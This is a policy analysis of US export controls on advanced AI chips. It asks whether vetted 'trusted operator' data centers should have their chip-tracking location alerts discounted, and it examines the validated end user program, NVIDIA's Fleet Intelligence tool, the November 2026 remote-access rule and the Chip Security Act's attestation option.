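# Trusted-operator status for data centers and the priority of chip-tracking alerts

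## Chip-tracking alerts and what it means to trust an operator

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips, the processors used to train and run large AI models, to China and a number of other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the restrictions. BIS can refuse to license a shipment to Shenzhen, but it has much more trouble controlling a chip that is lawfully exported to a data center in Malaysia and sent on to Shenzhen a month later. Lawmakers and chipmakers have therefore taken up chip tracking, which means confirming after the sale that a chip is still somewhere its export authorization allows.

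Large-scale chip tracking will generate alerts, which are notices that a chip's location is unconfirmed, looks wrong, or comes with signs of tampering. Many alerts will have ordinary explanations, and a large share will come from a few big companies because those companies hold most of the chips. The government could manage the load with a trusted-operator tier, in which it vets operators, gives a special status to those that pass, and treats their alerts as less urgent. An alert discount is any rule that makes a trusted operator's alert wait longer, need more evidence, or face fewer checks. It is an open question whether vetting, audits, and the threat of losing the status can justify such a discount.

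### Diversion and remote access

The case for the controls depends on China being short of advanced chips. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that China has less computing power, and of lower quality, than the United States and its allies, and that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described limited access to advanced chips as a major constraint. Each smuggled chip eases that constraint a little. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two leading AI supercomputers. Any such count is rough, but few people now dispute that the smuggling happens. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged it to senators on December 3, 2026.

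Diversion means moving a controlled chip to a place, user or use that its export authorization does not allow. Remote access is different because no hardware crosses a border, as when a company in Beijing rents time on a chip in Singapore and uses it over a network. This was a workaround for Chinese firms until BIS closed much of it with an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that overseas data centers now need a US license to supply China-headquartered firms with more than 12 million points of processing performance, and that those already above the limit have until February 17, 2027. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the same set of rules requires a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia,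 Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal.

Chip tracking helps with diversion but does very little about remote access. A chip in Singapore will pass every location check even if a forbidden customer is using it remotely, because the chip has not moved.

### Operators and tenants

Hyperscalers, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, are companies that run very large cloud data centers in many countries. They are the obvious candidates for trusted status, and at least one seems to have tracked its own hardware before any law required it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites a Reuters report that Google's parent, Alphabet, tracks the location of its in-house AI chips across all its data centers to guard against theft. Smaller cloud companies that buy AI chips and rent them out are called neoclouds.

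Both sorts of operator have tenants. Some tenants rent computing power, in which case the operator owns the chips, keeps the maintenance records and can usually explain why a machine stopped responding. Other tenants own their chips and rent only floor space, electricity and cooling, so the operator may control access to the building but know little about the machines. If a tenant's chip stops responding inside a trusted operator's building, it is not obvious whether the operator's reputation or the tenant's should count.

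### How an alert arises

The tracking method that has drawn the most attention measures how long a chip takes to reply to a message from a server at a known location. An early paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, judged such delay-based schemes the most promising option. Satellite positioning is a poor substitute because people can fake the signals, which often fail to get through a data center's walls, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out.

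Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip between a server and a chip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most 100 × *t* kilometers away. For example, BIS might authorize a chip for a data center near Kuala Lumpur, roughly 300 kilometers from Singapore. If the chip replies to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is within 400 kilometers of Singapore, which is consistent with its authorized location. If the reply takes 12 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 1,200 kilometers away, a range that includes Jakarta and Ho Chi Minh City. That slower reply fails to confirm that the chip stayed, but it doesn't show that the chip moved. A reply to a server in Hong Kong within 3 milliseconds, however, would put the chip within 300 kilometers of Hong Kong, which is some 2,500 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur. A network fault could not produce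 that result, because faults only add delay.

A missing or slow response from a chip is weak evidence because it has many possible causes. A fast response from the wrong region is strong evidence, and almost the only innocent explanation is a lawful move that someone forgot to record. Lowering the priority of both kinds of alert equally for trusted operators would ignore this difference.

Timing also has limited accuracy. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts it at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for mandatory tracking, puts it at about 50 miles. Either is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not to tell a building in Singapore from one just across the strait in Johor, Malaysia.

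The server must also verify that the right chip is answering; otherwise a smuggler could leave another machine behind to reply. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service does this with a signed integrity check. Software on the host machine collects measurements from the chip, a certificate built into the chip signs them, and a remote service compares them with reference values and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand. It works on NVIDIA's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation, so this evidence is unavailable for many chips already in use. (NVIDIA calls the process attestation. In export control, the word more often means an operator's formal statement that it can account for all its covered chips.) A failed check may mean that someone tampered with the chip or installed the wrong firmware.

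A diverted chip won't necessarily set off an alert. Voltgrid News relays a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place, so alerts will tend to catch those who are careless or underfunded.

### Innocent causes

Chip-tracking alerts can have ordinary causes. A technician may remove a faulty board and leave it on a shelf for three weeks, or send it to a repair depot in another country and get back a replacement with a different serial number. An operator may move a rack to a new building before anyone updates the register. A switch may fail, a cable may break, or traffic may take a longer route that makes every reply late. Retired chips stop replying permanently. The tracking software must be installed on each machine with a valid enrollment token, and those tokens expire. Some sites never reply because their owners keep them off outside networks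 for security. For these sites, the Center for AI Safety suggests periodic on-site audits.

Large fleets produce such events constantly. Suppose an operator has 100,000 chips, each chip is checked once a day, and one check in 10,000 fails for an innocent reason, a rate assumed here for easy arithmetic. That makes ten false alerts a day. If each takes an analyst half a day to clear, this fleet would occupy five analysts full time, and a fleet of a million chips would occupy fifty. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained, so the agency can't supply these analysts. Tracking was meant to direct those resources toward suspicious cases, and this many false alerts would defeat that purpose.

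The sum somewhat overstates the burden, because many alerts can share one cause. A single failed switch can stop hundreds of chips from reporting at once, but an investigator needs to explain only that one failure. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* describes a dashboard that already groups alerts by machine.

The harder problem is that a stolen chip being shipped to Shenzhen goes silent just as a chip under repair does. Retirement is the best cover for theft, because everyone expects a retired chip to stay silent. Investigators can tell these cases apart using paperwork and physical evidence, such as a repair ticket, the replacement chip's serial number, or a witness to the shredding, but the operator holds nearly all of it. To clear an alert, an investigator therefore has to trust the operator's records at some point, whether or not there is a formal trusted-operator tier.

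### Chip tracking in December 2026

Much of this has yet to take effect. NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as an optional service, and said at the time that its chips contain no hardware tracking technology. Reuters, as relayed by TechInformed, described software that could estimate which country a chip is in from the delay in reaching NVIDIA's servers. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA said it would require the tool for neoclouds outside the United States. It said the tool now covers more than 100,000 data center chips and that it would continue to check customer sites in person after shipment. Voltgrid News noted that the company gave no start date or list of chip models, and did not say what happens to an operator that declines.

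The requirement applies to smaller foreign cloud providers but not to the American hyperscalers. This looks a little like a trusted tier, but it is a supplier's commercial policy and involves no government vetting.

NVIDIA's tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, but it does not feed alerts into a government queue, and NVIDIA has not said whether BIS will see the data at other times. The alerts that operators see today mostly concern machine health, such as errors and temperature. According to NVIDIA's guide, operators assign each machine to a location group themselves and can mute a type of alert, which mutes it for the whole fleet. These controls are sensible in a maintenance tool, but a regulator who relied on the same dashboard would also want the underlying records.

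Chip tracking may soon be a legal requirement. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to verify where exported AI chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists pings, site inspections and company attestations as options. The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which NVIDIA is a member, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them.

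In July congressional leaders moved to put the bill, with two other chip measures, into the defense authorization act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On December 3 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed, Faisal reported, but as of December 4 the leaders had not released the final text. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. If the final text keeps that deadline, a binding rule could come as late as the end of 2027.

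### Four ways to discount an alert

If BIS does receive a stream of location alerts, it could be more lenient with trusted operators in at least four ways, and these fail in different ways.

The mildest form of trust is a longer grace period. An ordinary operator might have three days to explain a silent chip, and a trusted one might have thirty. Every alert still gets an answer eventually, but a chip can be moved a long way in thirty days. Late review also depends on the records still being available. NVIDIA's service keeps data for 365 days by default, and the operator can change the setting.

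BIS could instead set a higher threshold for opening a case at a trusted operator. One silent chip would not be enough, but fifty at the same site would, as would one silent chip together with a suspicious shipping record. This would remove most false alarms, but an insider who learned the threshold could keep stealing chips indefinitely by staying below it.

Random sampling avoids that weakness. Suppose BIS investigates a random one in ten of a trusted operator's alerts. A thief who takes one chip has a 90 percent chance of escaping review, but if he takes ten, each with its own alert, his chance falls to about 35 percent (0.9 to the tenth power), and it keeps falling with each additional chip. Nobody inside the company can know which alerts BIS will investigate. Sampling assumes, however, that an investigator who reviews an alert caused by a theft will recognize the theft, and a well-forged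 repair ticket might prevent that.

The last form is to close the alert on the operator's attestation alone. This costs the government almost nothing but adds no independent evidence, so its value depends on how well the operator knows its own fleet and what it stands to lose by making a false statement. A company can attest in good faith and still be wrong if a warehouse manager is secretly selling chips.

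These can be combined, and a fast answer from the wrong region could be exempt from all of them.

### Licensing, inspection and alert priority

Governments can separately grant trusted operators three privileges that discussions of the subject tend to conflate. Easier licensing lets the operator skip some or all of the case-by-case review before a chip ships. Fewer physical inspections means that officials visit less often after the chip ships, when nothing in particular has gone wrong. Lower alert priority applies when something may have gone wrong with a specific chip.

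The first two rest on a general judgment about whether the company is competent, screens its customers, and has behaved well. The third needs that judgment too, but it also has to account for a specific piece of evidence against the company. A good record makes an innocent explanation more likely, but it doesn't provide one. It is consistent to think that Microsoft should get its licenses quickly and that BIS should still ask at once why 200 of its chips have gone missing.

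The privileges are in some tension with each other. A government that waives license review and makes fewer visits has fewer chances to notice a problem, so it relies more on the remaining signals. Granting all three privileges to the same company based on the same vetting removes several protections at once, and an error in the vetting affects all of them.

Customers who pass private vetting do not reliably get even the first privilege. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers who had already passed screening and background checks now face "an entirely new layer of compliance" under the November rules.

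As of early December 2026, no rule ranks chip-tracking alerts by the operator's status, so giving trusted operators' alerts a different priority is still only a proposal. Existing trusted-operator programs ease licensing or inspection. The closest American model for data centers is BIS's validated end user program, which approves foreign facilities in advance to receive listed items without a license for each shipment.

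## What the US validated end-user program demands of data centers

In 2007 BIS began approving companies in China in advance to receive certain controlled goods. Companies in India are also eligible for this validated end user (VEU) program, which BIS opened to data centers on October 2, 2024. Exporters can ship to an approved data center "under a general EAR [Export Administration Regulations] authorization instead of a license" (BIS, 2025).

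BIS therefore had to decide what it needed to know about an operator before it stopped reviewing that operator's shipments one by one. Its regulations are a good guide to what vetting could establish, and so to how far vetting could justify giving a trusted operator's alerts lower priority.

### The application

The Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) let data centers apply from any country where advanced AI chips need a license, except countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), which include China. An exporter could also apply on a data center's behalf. BIS expected about ten applications, few enough for officials to examine each one closely.

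A rejected applicant lost little, since it could still seek ordinary licenses and the rejection triggered no new license requirement. Applying is therefore a poor signal of honesty. A company with something to hide could also have applied, although it would have had to hand over a lot of information first.

The applicant had to describe its ownership, subsidiaries, joint ventures and relationships with governments and militaries, and disclose any dealings with organizations on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that face special license requirements. It had to give the address of every site where it would use the chips, and someone with authority to bind the company had to sign a promise to follow the program's terms. BIS treated all of this as a continuing representation, so the company had to report any material change promptly, including while the application was pending.

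These disclosures work best against front companies, which exist to buy chips and pass them on. A front company would struggle to show a believable ownership history, a working site and a set of customers. The disclosures are almost no help against a dishonest warehouse manager at a real company, because ownership records don't reveal an employee's plans.

BIS also asked which controlled items the data center needed, why it needed them, and how much computing power each intended use would take. This may be the most useful part of the application for preventing diversion, because an operator might sell chips it can't use. Suppose an operator has enough electricity for 20,000 chips and asks for 50,000. A reviewer could ask where the other 30,000 are going, and an honest company with plans to expand could point to a construction contract. But the check only catches diversion large enough to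 distort the order. A reviewer couldn't tell from an order for 20,000 chips that 50 of them were meant for a reseller.

Applicants also had to list their current and potential customers, unless a law or some other exceptional circumstance prevented it. A customer list helps BIS find forbidden remote users but is less useful against diversion.

Customers who keep their own chips in someone else's data center raise a different issue because they can take the chips away. The October 2024 terms seem to have excluded most of these chips. BIS's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, the text of section 748.15 of the regulations, allowed an approved data center operator to use the chips it received only at its own facility. (Companies in the older general program could also use a facility over which they had effective control.) On a natural reading, the operator's VEU status would not have covered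 chips that a customer bought for itself. If BIS took the same approach to tracking, an alert from a customer's chip would be treated no differently because of the operator's status.

### The committee and the host government

An End-User Review Committee decides on applications. The Department of Commerce chairs it, and the Departments of State, Defense and Energy are also members, with other agencies joining as appropriate. The committee considers the applicant's compliance record, its ability to guard against diversion and misuse of computing power, and its relationships with American and foreign companies. It also considers whether officials need to visit before approval, so it could approve a data center without a visit.

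BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* gives the committee 30 calendar days to decide after a complete application reaches all the agencies. That is not long to review an operator with a dozen sites, although time spent waiting for more information doesn't count toward the limit.

Approving an operator requires a unanimous committee vote, while removing one requires only a majority. The committee can therefore remove an operator more easily than it can approve one, but a single agency has less power over removal than over approval. The Defense Department, for example, could block an application by itself, but if it came to distrust an approved operator, it would have to persuade other agencies or take the dispute to a more senior committee. Supplement No. 9 has no emergency procedure for an operator that suddenly can't account for its chips, so an alert discount that depended on VEU status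 would need its own way to be switched off quickly.

The applicant's national government also had to contact the Commerce and State Departments and give assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology, and the committee would look at the country's own export controls. These requirements make diversion less likely where the state is the weak point, for example if local customs officers don't check outgoing shipments or a ministry wants the chips for a partner in Beijing. But a government can't give a meaningful assurance about theft by a private employee, and its promise is weak evidence of how carefully officials at a particular port inspect containers.

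### Physical, cyber and personnel security

The October 2024 rule mostly required applicants to describe their own security: how they guarded each site, who could enter it, how they logged activity, and how they would investigate and report an incident. BIS could then attach conditions to the approval letter based on the risk, such as a ban on access by anyone working for a party on the Entity List.

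In January 2025 BIS added fixed standards as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's plan to license advanced chips worldwide. BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* contains most of them. An approved data center could not have windows in its server core. It needed either guards on patrol at all hours or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. It also needed procedures to prevent the seizure of chips, and hardware and software that could detect tampering.

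Guards and locked doors make a break-in less likely and stop most employees from carrying chips out. They are much less effective against someone with permission to remove hardware. A technician with a valid work order can walk a board past the guard without raising suspicion, and confirming that the board reached the repair depot depends on paperwork the technician may have written.

Data centers had to meet FedRAMP High, the cybersecurity standard that the US government applies to cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to certify this every year. Most of the required controls protect data and AI models, so they have little to do with chips leaving the building. Good access controls do make it harder for a thief to edit the equipment register and mark a stolen chip as retired. However, the assessor certifies only that the operator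 has the right controls, which doesn't involve counting the chips.

The rules on staff show that BIS was most worried about agents of foreign governments. Operators had to check anyone with unescorted access against American sanctions lists. They had to exclude people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a D:5 country or Macau, and look harder at those who had worked for companies from such places. These checks would help against foreign agents, but smuggling also attracts people who want the money, and a warehouse manager with gambling debts and no connection to China would pass the checks. Operators also had to run a program to detect insider threats, which might catch that manager, depending on how well the company ran it.

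Two further requirements in Supplement No. 10 cover periods when tracking is weak. The operator and its chip supplier had to agree on a security plan for shipments, with approved carriers, a documented chain of custody and an inspection on arrival. The operator also had to report any theft, loss or tampering to BIS within 30 days. A tracking tool that runs on the host machine can't report on a chip that is still in its box, so if someone steals the box between the airport and the data center, the first evidence may be a short count when the shipment reaches the loading dock.

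The other requirement was that operators have verifiable procedures for disposing of retired chips, which addresses the risk that a thief will pass off a working chip as scrap. BIS did not specify how to verify these procedures. A video of the chips being shredded, with their serial numbers legible, would be fairly good evidence and much stronger than a certificate from a scrap dealer.

Supplement No. 10 also required operators to end their dependence on advanced chips and networking equipment from companies in D:5 countries. That may protect the data center against spying or sabotage, but it has no obvious effect on whether American chips leave the facility.

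### Inventory reports and site visits

Under the October 2024 rule, an approved data center had to send BIS a report twice a year. The report had to cover its current inventory of items received under the program, when each item arrived and who received it, how the data center was using its computing power, and a list of customers with their usage. Exporters had to notify the data center in writing of what they were shipping, and companies that shipped from a third country had to report the quantities to BIS. In principle, BIS could compare these records and notice if, for example, companies shipped 10,000 chips but the data center's inventory listed only 9,800.

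The inventory reports provide real evidence about diversion, but they arrive slowly. The report for January to June was due on July 15, and the report for July to December was due on January 15. If someone stole a chip on July 1, the first report to show the loss would be due 198 days later. A system that checks each chip daily could raise an alert the next morning. BIS could not sensibly ignore that alert on the assumption that the inventory report would catch the problem.

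The reports are also fairly coarse. The October 2024 rule called for a record of inventory and did not mention serial numbers. A thief who replaces a working chip with a dead one of the same model leaves the count unchanged. The signed integrity check in NVIDIA's tracking tool would be better at detecting this swap because it identifies the individual chip.

Supplement No. 10 went further by requiring a full chip accounting for each facility, covering the company and all its parents and subsidiaries, every February 1 and August 1. The accounting had to include chips lost to "loss, damage, failure, relocation, and resale". These same events cause innocent alerts, so the figures would have let BIS compare an operator's losses with those of its peers. Large losses would stand out, but small ones would not. At an assumed normal retirement rate of 2 percent a year, an operator with 100,000 chips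 writes off 2,000 annually. If an employee steals 100 more and records them as failures, the rate rises to 2.1 percent, which looks like an ordinary bad year.

US officials can use site visits to check whether an operator's paperwork is true. The operator had to agree to reviews by US officials before approval, and BIS could then review its records periodically and ask to do so on site. Under Supplement No. 10, the operator also had to keep records for five years and cooperate with audits of its facilities. Visits make it riskier to file a false report, particularly if inspectors choose which racks to open. But neither section 748.15 nor Supplement No. 10 sets a minimum number of visits or a number of chips to check, so an operator could in theory go years without a BIS visit.

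The October 2024 rule also barred an approved data center from transferring chips within its country, except between its own approved locations. This would have made alerts easier to interpret. If a chip appeared to be anywhere other than an approved address, either the operator had broken the rule or the reading was wrong. The operator couldn't explain the alert by saying it had lawfully sold the chip to someone else in the country. Timing measurements could help enforce this rule across a large country, but not within a city.

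### The threat of losing the status

BIS could revise, suspend or revoke VEU status, entirely or in part, and it has used this power, most recently against chip plants in China in 2025. Under Supplement No. 10, an operator that committed a violation could lose its status in one country or worldwide, and could face denied licenses and other penalties.

Losing the ability to import chips freely could delay entire data centers for a large cloud company, so its executives would have strong reasons to prevent diversion. An employee who steals chips might lose his job and go to prison, but he doesn't bear the company's losses from a delayed data center. Revocation therefore deters theft by employees only indirectly, by giving executives a reason to watch their staff.

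The risk of losing validated status also gives operators a reason not to report losses. Supplement No. 10 required an operator to tell BIS if it failed to meet any of the requirements at any time. An executive who discovers that 40 chips are missing has to weigh that duty against the risk to the company's status. If BIS punishes every reported loss severely, it may hear about fewer losses. Partial revocation could help, since BIS could suspend one site and leave the rest alone, but the regulations do not provide for milder treatment of operators who come forward.

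The conditions could also lapse without any wrongdoing. Under section 748.15, they stop binding an operator once its chips no longer need a license for its country, though BIS can still review records of the earlier shipments. If an alert discount were based on an operator's VEU commitments and BIS lifted the license requirement for, say, Thailand, the commitments would lapse there but the discount might well continue.

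### Universal and national status

The AI Diffusion Rule also split the Data Center VEU into universal and national status. Companies headquartered in the United States or a small group of favored allied countries could apply for universal status, which let them build data centers across most of the world under one authorization. Companies headquartered elsewhere, except in Macau or the D:5 countries, could apply for national status, which covered a single country. National status also depended on an arrangement between the operator's government and the United States, and the operator could lose the status if either side ended the arrangement.

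Universal status limited where a company could put its computing power, measured as the total processing performance (TPP) of its advanced chips. The company could place no more than 25 percent outside the favored countries and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half of their total in the United States. An American company with a million identical chips could therefore place at most 500,000 abroad, including at most 250,000 outside the favored countries and at most 70,000 in, for example, Malaysia.

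Most of the VEU terms are meant to make diversion less likely. The allocation limits reduce how many chips a company could lose in one place if the other terms failed. The limits are loose for that purpose, since 70,000 advanced chips would be a very large loss. BIS also had broader reasons for wanting computing power to stay in the United States and allied countries.

BIS asked less of universal applicants in two ways that matter for chip tracking. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748*, only applicants for national status had to list their customers and show how they could verify that their chips had not left the approved country. BIS gave "ping times to nearby secure servers" as an example of such verification, so it had written delay-based tracking into a trusted-operator program by January 2025.

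The exemption for universal applicants concerned what they had to demonstrate in advance. BIS set no rule for ranking the alerts that a location-verification system might produce. The exemption still looks a little like an alert discount, since the more trusted group had to provide less location evidence. At least some of the difference had a practical reason. A company with universal status could move its own chips between countries with 60 days' notice to BIS, so testing whether a chip had stayed in one country made less sense. BIS could have required these companies to show that each chip was in the country they had last reported, but it did not.

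### From non-enforcement to rescission

The Diffusion Rule hardly took effect in practice. BIS (2025) required companies to comply with most of it by May 15, 2025, and to meet the baseline security, AI cybersecurity and personnel standards by January 15, 2026. In May 2025, under the Trump administration, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

Supplement No. 10, including its rules about windows and guard patrols, stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another year and a half and was still there in late August 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), a law firm alert, describes a "lack of clarity" during this period about which elements of the rule remained valid.

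On November 19, 2026, BIS formally rescinded the regulations that implemented the Diffusion Rule and stated that it had never enforced them. It did so in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the interim final rule that also introduced the new limits on remote access. The rule amended ten parts of the regulations, including Part 748, which contains the VEU program.

Universal and national status almost certainly no longer exist. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an article for investors, reports that BIS deleted the list of favored countries and the export classification for AI model weights. The 25 and 7 percent limits depended on that list, and Supplement No. 10's restrictions on training AI models depended on that classification, so neither could work as written.

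The status of the October 2024 version is less clear. Gayed reports that BIS "removed the Data Center VEU framework" from section 748.15, which suggests that data centers are out of the program entirely. But the October 2024 rule came before the Diffusion Rule and did not rely on its country list. In its summary of the November rule, BIS announces only that it is rescinding the Diffusion Rule's own regulations, so it may have removed the January 2025 additions and restored the earlier text. Gayed's report is more specific, but this narrower reading fits BIS's description better, so an operator should not assume that it can still apply.

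Whether the October 2024 program survives matters most to locally owned data centers in the five countries, including Malaysia, where the November rule added a license requirement but excluded companies headquartered in the United States. If the program survives, a Malaysian operator could apply for VEU status, which would remove the need for a license for each shipment. If it does not, the operator's suppliers must apply for a license each time, however good the operator's security is.

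### Whether BIS ever approved a data center

BIS probably never approved a data center under the program. Exporters can use the VEU authorization only for companies named in a public list, Supplement No. 7, so an approved data center would appear there. The list in BIS's *Applications (classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation*, current to May 17, 2026, had changed only twice since October 2024. The first change, in December 2024, came from BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), whose full title mentions removals from the VEU program. The second, effective December 31, 2025, withdrew status from the chip plants in China. The remaining entries included Applied Materials, Lam Research, a Boeing composites plant in Tianjin and GE's operations in India, all under the general program.

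BIS therefore seems to have gone more than 19 months without adding a data center. An approval between May and November 2026 is possible but would be surprising, because the agency had already disavowed the January 2025 framework.

The regulations show what BIS thought it should check, but there is no record of how applicants performed, how often inspectors found discrepancies, or whether approved data centers lost fewer chips than others. A supporter of alert discounts can reasonably argue that a company able to meet all these terms would pose less risk than one that couldn't, but there is no experience with the Data Center VEU from which to estimate how much less.

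### A license privilege

The United States has since used advance approval in a July 2026 rule for the United Arab Emirates. Like the Data Center VEU, the rule ties access to chips to whether an entity is approved.

Section 748.15 covers who is eligible, where they can be, what they can receive and how they can use it, along with certificates, reports, shipment notices and records. It has no provision on how quickly BIS should respond when a chip goes missing, or on whether an approved operator's explanation deserves more credit. The closest provision was Supplement No. 10's 30-day limit for reporting thefts and losses in transit, but that deadline applied to the operator and gave BIS no reason to wait before asking about a loss.

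The program's terms weigh against giving a validated operator's chip-tracking alerts lower priority. BIS offered to review less before a chip shipped, and in return the operator agreed to report more, keep more records and admit inspectors afterwards. If BIS gave the operator's alerts less attention, it would lose some of the oversight it gained in exchange for dropping the license review.

This vetting could still help BIS review alerts faster. If a chip at an approved data center stopped reporting, BIS would already have the site's address, a recent inventory, a list of customers, and the operator's agreement to let inspectors in. An analyst might need twenty minutes to clear an alert that would take half a day at an unknown company. That would reduce the backlog without requiring BIS to skip any alerts.

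## Lighter rules for US-headquartered operators

The validated end user program required operators to apply for privileges and give BIS a good deal of information first. Three newer provisions use a simpler criterion, favoring companies headquartered in the United States. BIS put one into force in November 2026, and the other two are in bills that congressional leaders want to pass with the annual defense authorization act. The hyperscalers probably gain most, since they run very large data centers abroad.

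The provision in force and one of the bills ease licensing. The other bill, the Chip Security Act, could let an American operator avoid producing any location alerts.

### The five-country exclusion

Since November 19, exporters have needed a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion unacceptable. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries. But exporters that meet certain reporting requirements do not need this license if the company receiving the chips, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States.

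As Morrison Foerster describes the rule, eligibility depends on the ultimate consignee or end user, meaning the company that finally receives or uses the chips. Microsoft's Malaysian subsidiary would therefore qualify through its parent, while a Malaysian-owned data center would not, even if it bought the same servers from the same supplier and guarded them better.

The exporter, the reexporter (who sends chips from one foreign country to another) or the transferor (who hands them over within a country) must file the report. BIS's summary of the rule does not list what a report must contain. The contents matter for tracking because a report with serial numbers would give BIS a register of chips to check later, while one with only totals might show that 8,000 chips went to Johor but not which ones.

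Either kind of report covers only the delivery. If an employee steals 30 of those chips a year later, the person responsible for reporting the transfer is the thief, who will not report it. When BIS excludes a shipment from licensing, it also loses the ability to set license conditions, such as regular inventories or a ban on moving the chips.

The exclusion doesn't specify how BIS should treat an alert, and the separate limits on remote access still apply to American operators. BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower standing in the export control system. That gives Malaysia some reason to care about what leaves an American-owned site. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, so the terms could still change.

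### Attestation in place of location checks

An operator might be able to comply with the Chip Security Act, usually described as a chip-tracking bill, without tracking anything. In June 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan proposed adding the act to the defense bill, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). His text would give Commerce a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips. The mechanism could be a location check using a trusted server, a periodic audit at the site, or a periodic attestation that the operator can account for all its covered chips.

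A company headquartered in the United States can attest, as can its subsidiaries and any other entity that Commerce considers reliable. That last group could in principle include a company from Japan or Malaysia. The American company must certify, in a way that others can verify, that it has continuous and secure control of the chips and of their operation, repair and disposal.

This condition is oddly drafted because it mentions only US-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries. It could mean that a reliable foreign company can attest without certifying its control. It could also mean that a foreign company's attestation counts only if an American company controls the chips, which would make the option nearly useless to most foreign operators. Commerce would have to settle the meaning in its regulations.

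Huizenga's text may also leave a gap around repairs. The company certifies its control of repair only "to the extent" that it does the work itself or directly supervises it. A board sent to an independent depot in another country may therefore fall outside the certificate, even though a fake repair is one of the easier ways to hide a theft. The operator would still have to account for the board in its attestation, but it could do so by citing the depot's paperwork.

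An operator that only houses a tenant's chips probably couldn't attest for them, because it doesn't operate them. The tenant would have to attest for itself, if it qualified, or use another mechanism.

Commerce could decide that a signed attestation isn't enough, because the mechanism has to enable "reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone to a destination of concern, which means a country under a US arms embargo or any other country that Commerce names. But the bill lists attestation by name, so an operator would have a good argument that it meets this standard.

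The text also lets Commerce vary the mechanism by region and by party, based on national security interests, foreign policy and its own assessment of diversion risk. For example, Commerce could require daily location checks from a neocloud in Malaysia but only two letters a year from Microsoft.

### How the bill changed

The July 15, 2025, draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) contains an earlier form of the attestation option. The House Foreign Affairs Committee kept the draft's one-year deadline in the version it passed in March 2026, and Huizenga kept it in June. Much else changed between the 2025 draft and the June text.

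| | July 2025 draft | June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Who can vouch for the chips | US-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries | The same companies, plus any entity Commerce finds reliable |
| What the American company certifies | Secure control and operation | Secure control, operation, repair and disposal |
| What the mechanism must establish | The chip's location | Whether the chip has gone to a destination of concern |
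| Different mechanisms for different companies | No provision | Commerce may allow them |
| Reports to BIS | Mandatory when a license holder has credible information of a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | Commerce may require them when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern |

The June text sets stricter requirements for an American company that wants to attest, but it is looser in most other respects. If a chip that BIS authorized for Kuala Lumpur turned up in Bangkok, the 2025 draft would have required the license holder to report a wrong location. Under the June text, a check that places the chip in Bangkok also confirms that it is not in China, so the mechanism has worked as intended. If Bangkok is only a stop on the way to Shenzhen, BIS loses an early warning. Commerce could restore that warning by naming Thailand a destination of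 concern, but that would be a drastic step against a country that hosts American data centers.

The change in reporting matters most for alerts. The 2025 draft required Commerce to make license holders report promptly. Under the June text, Commerce's final rule "may include a reporting requirement", so Commerce could write a rule that requires operators to run checks but not to report failed ones to BIS.

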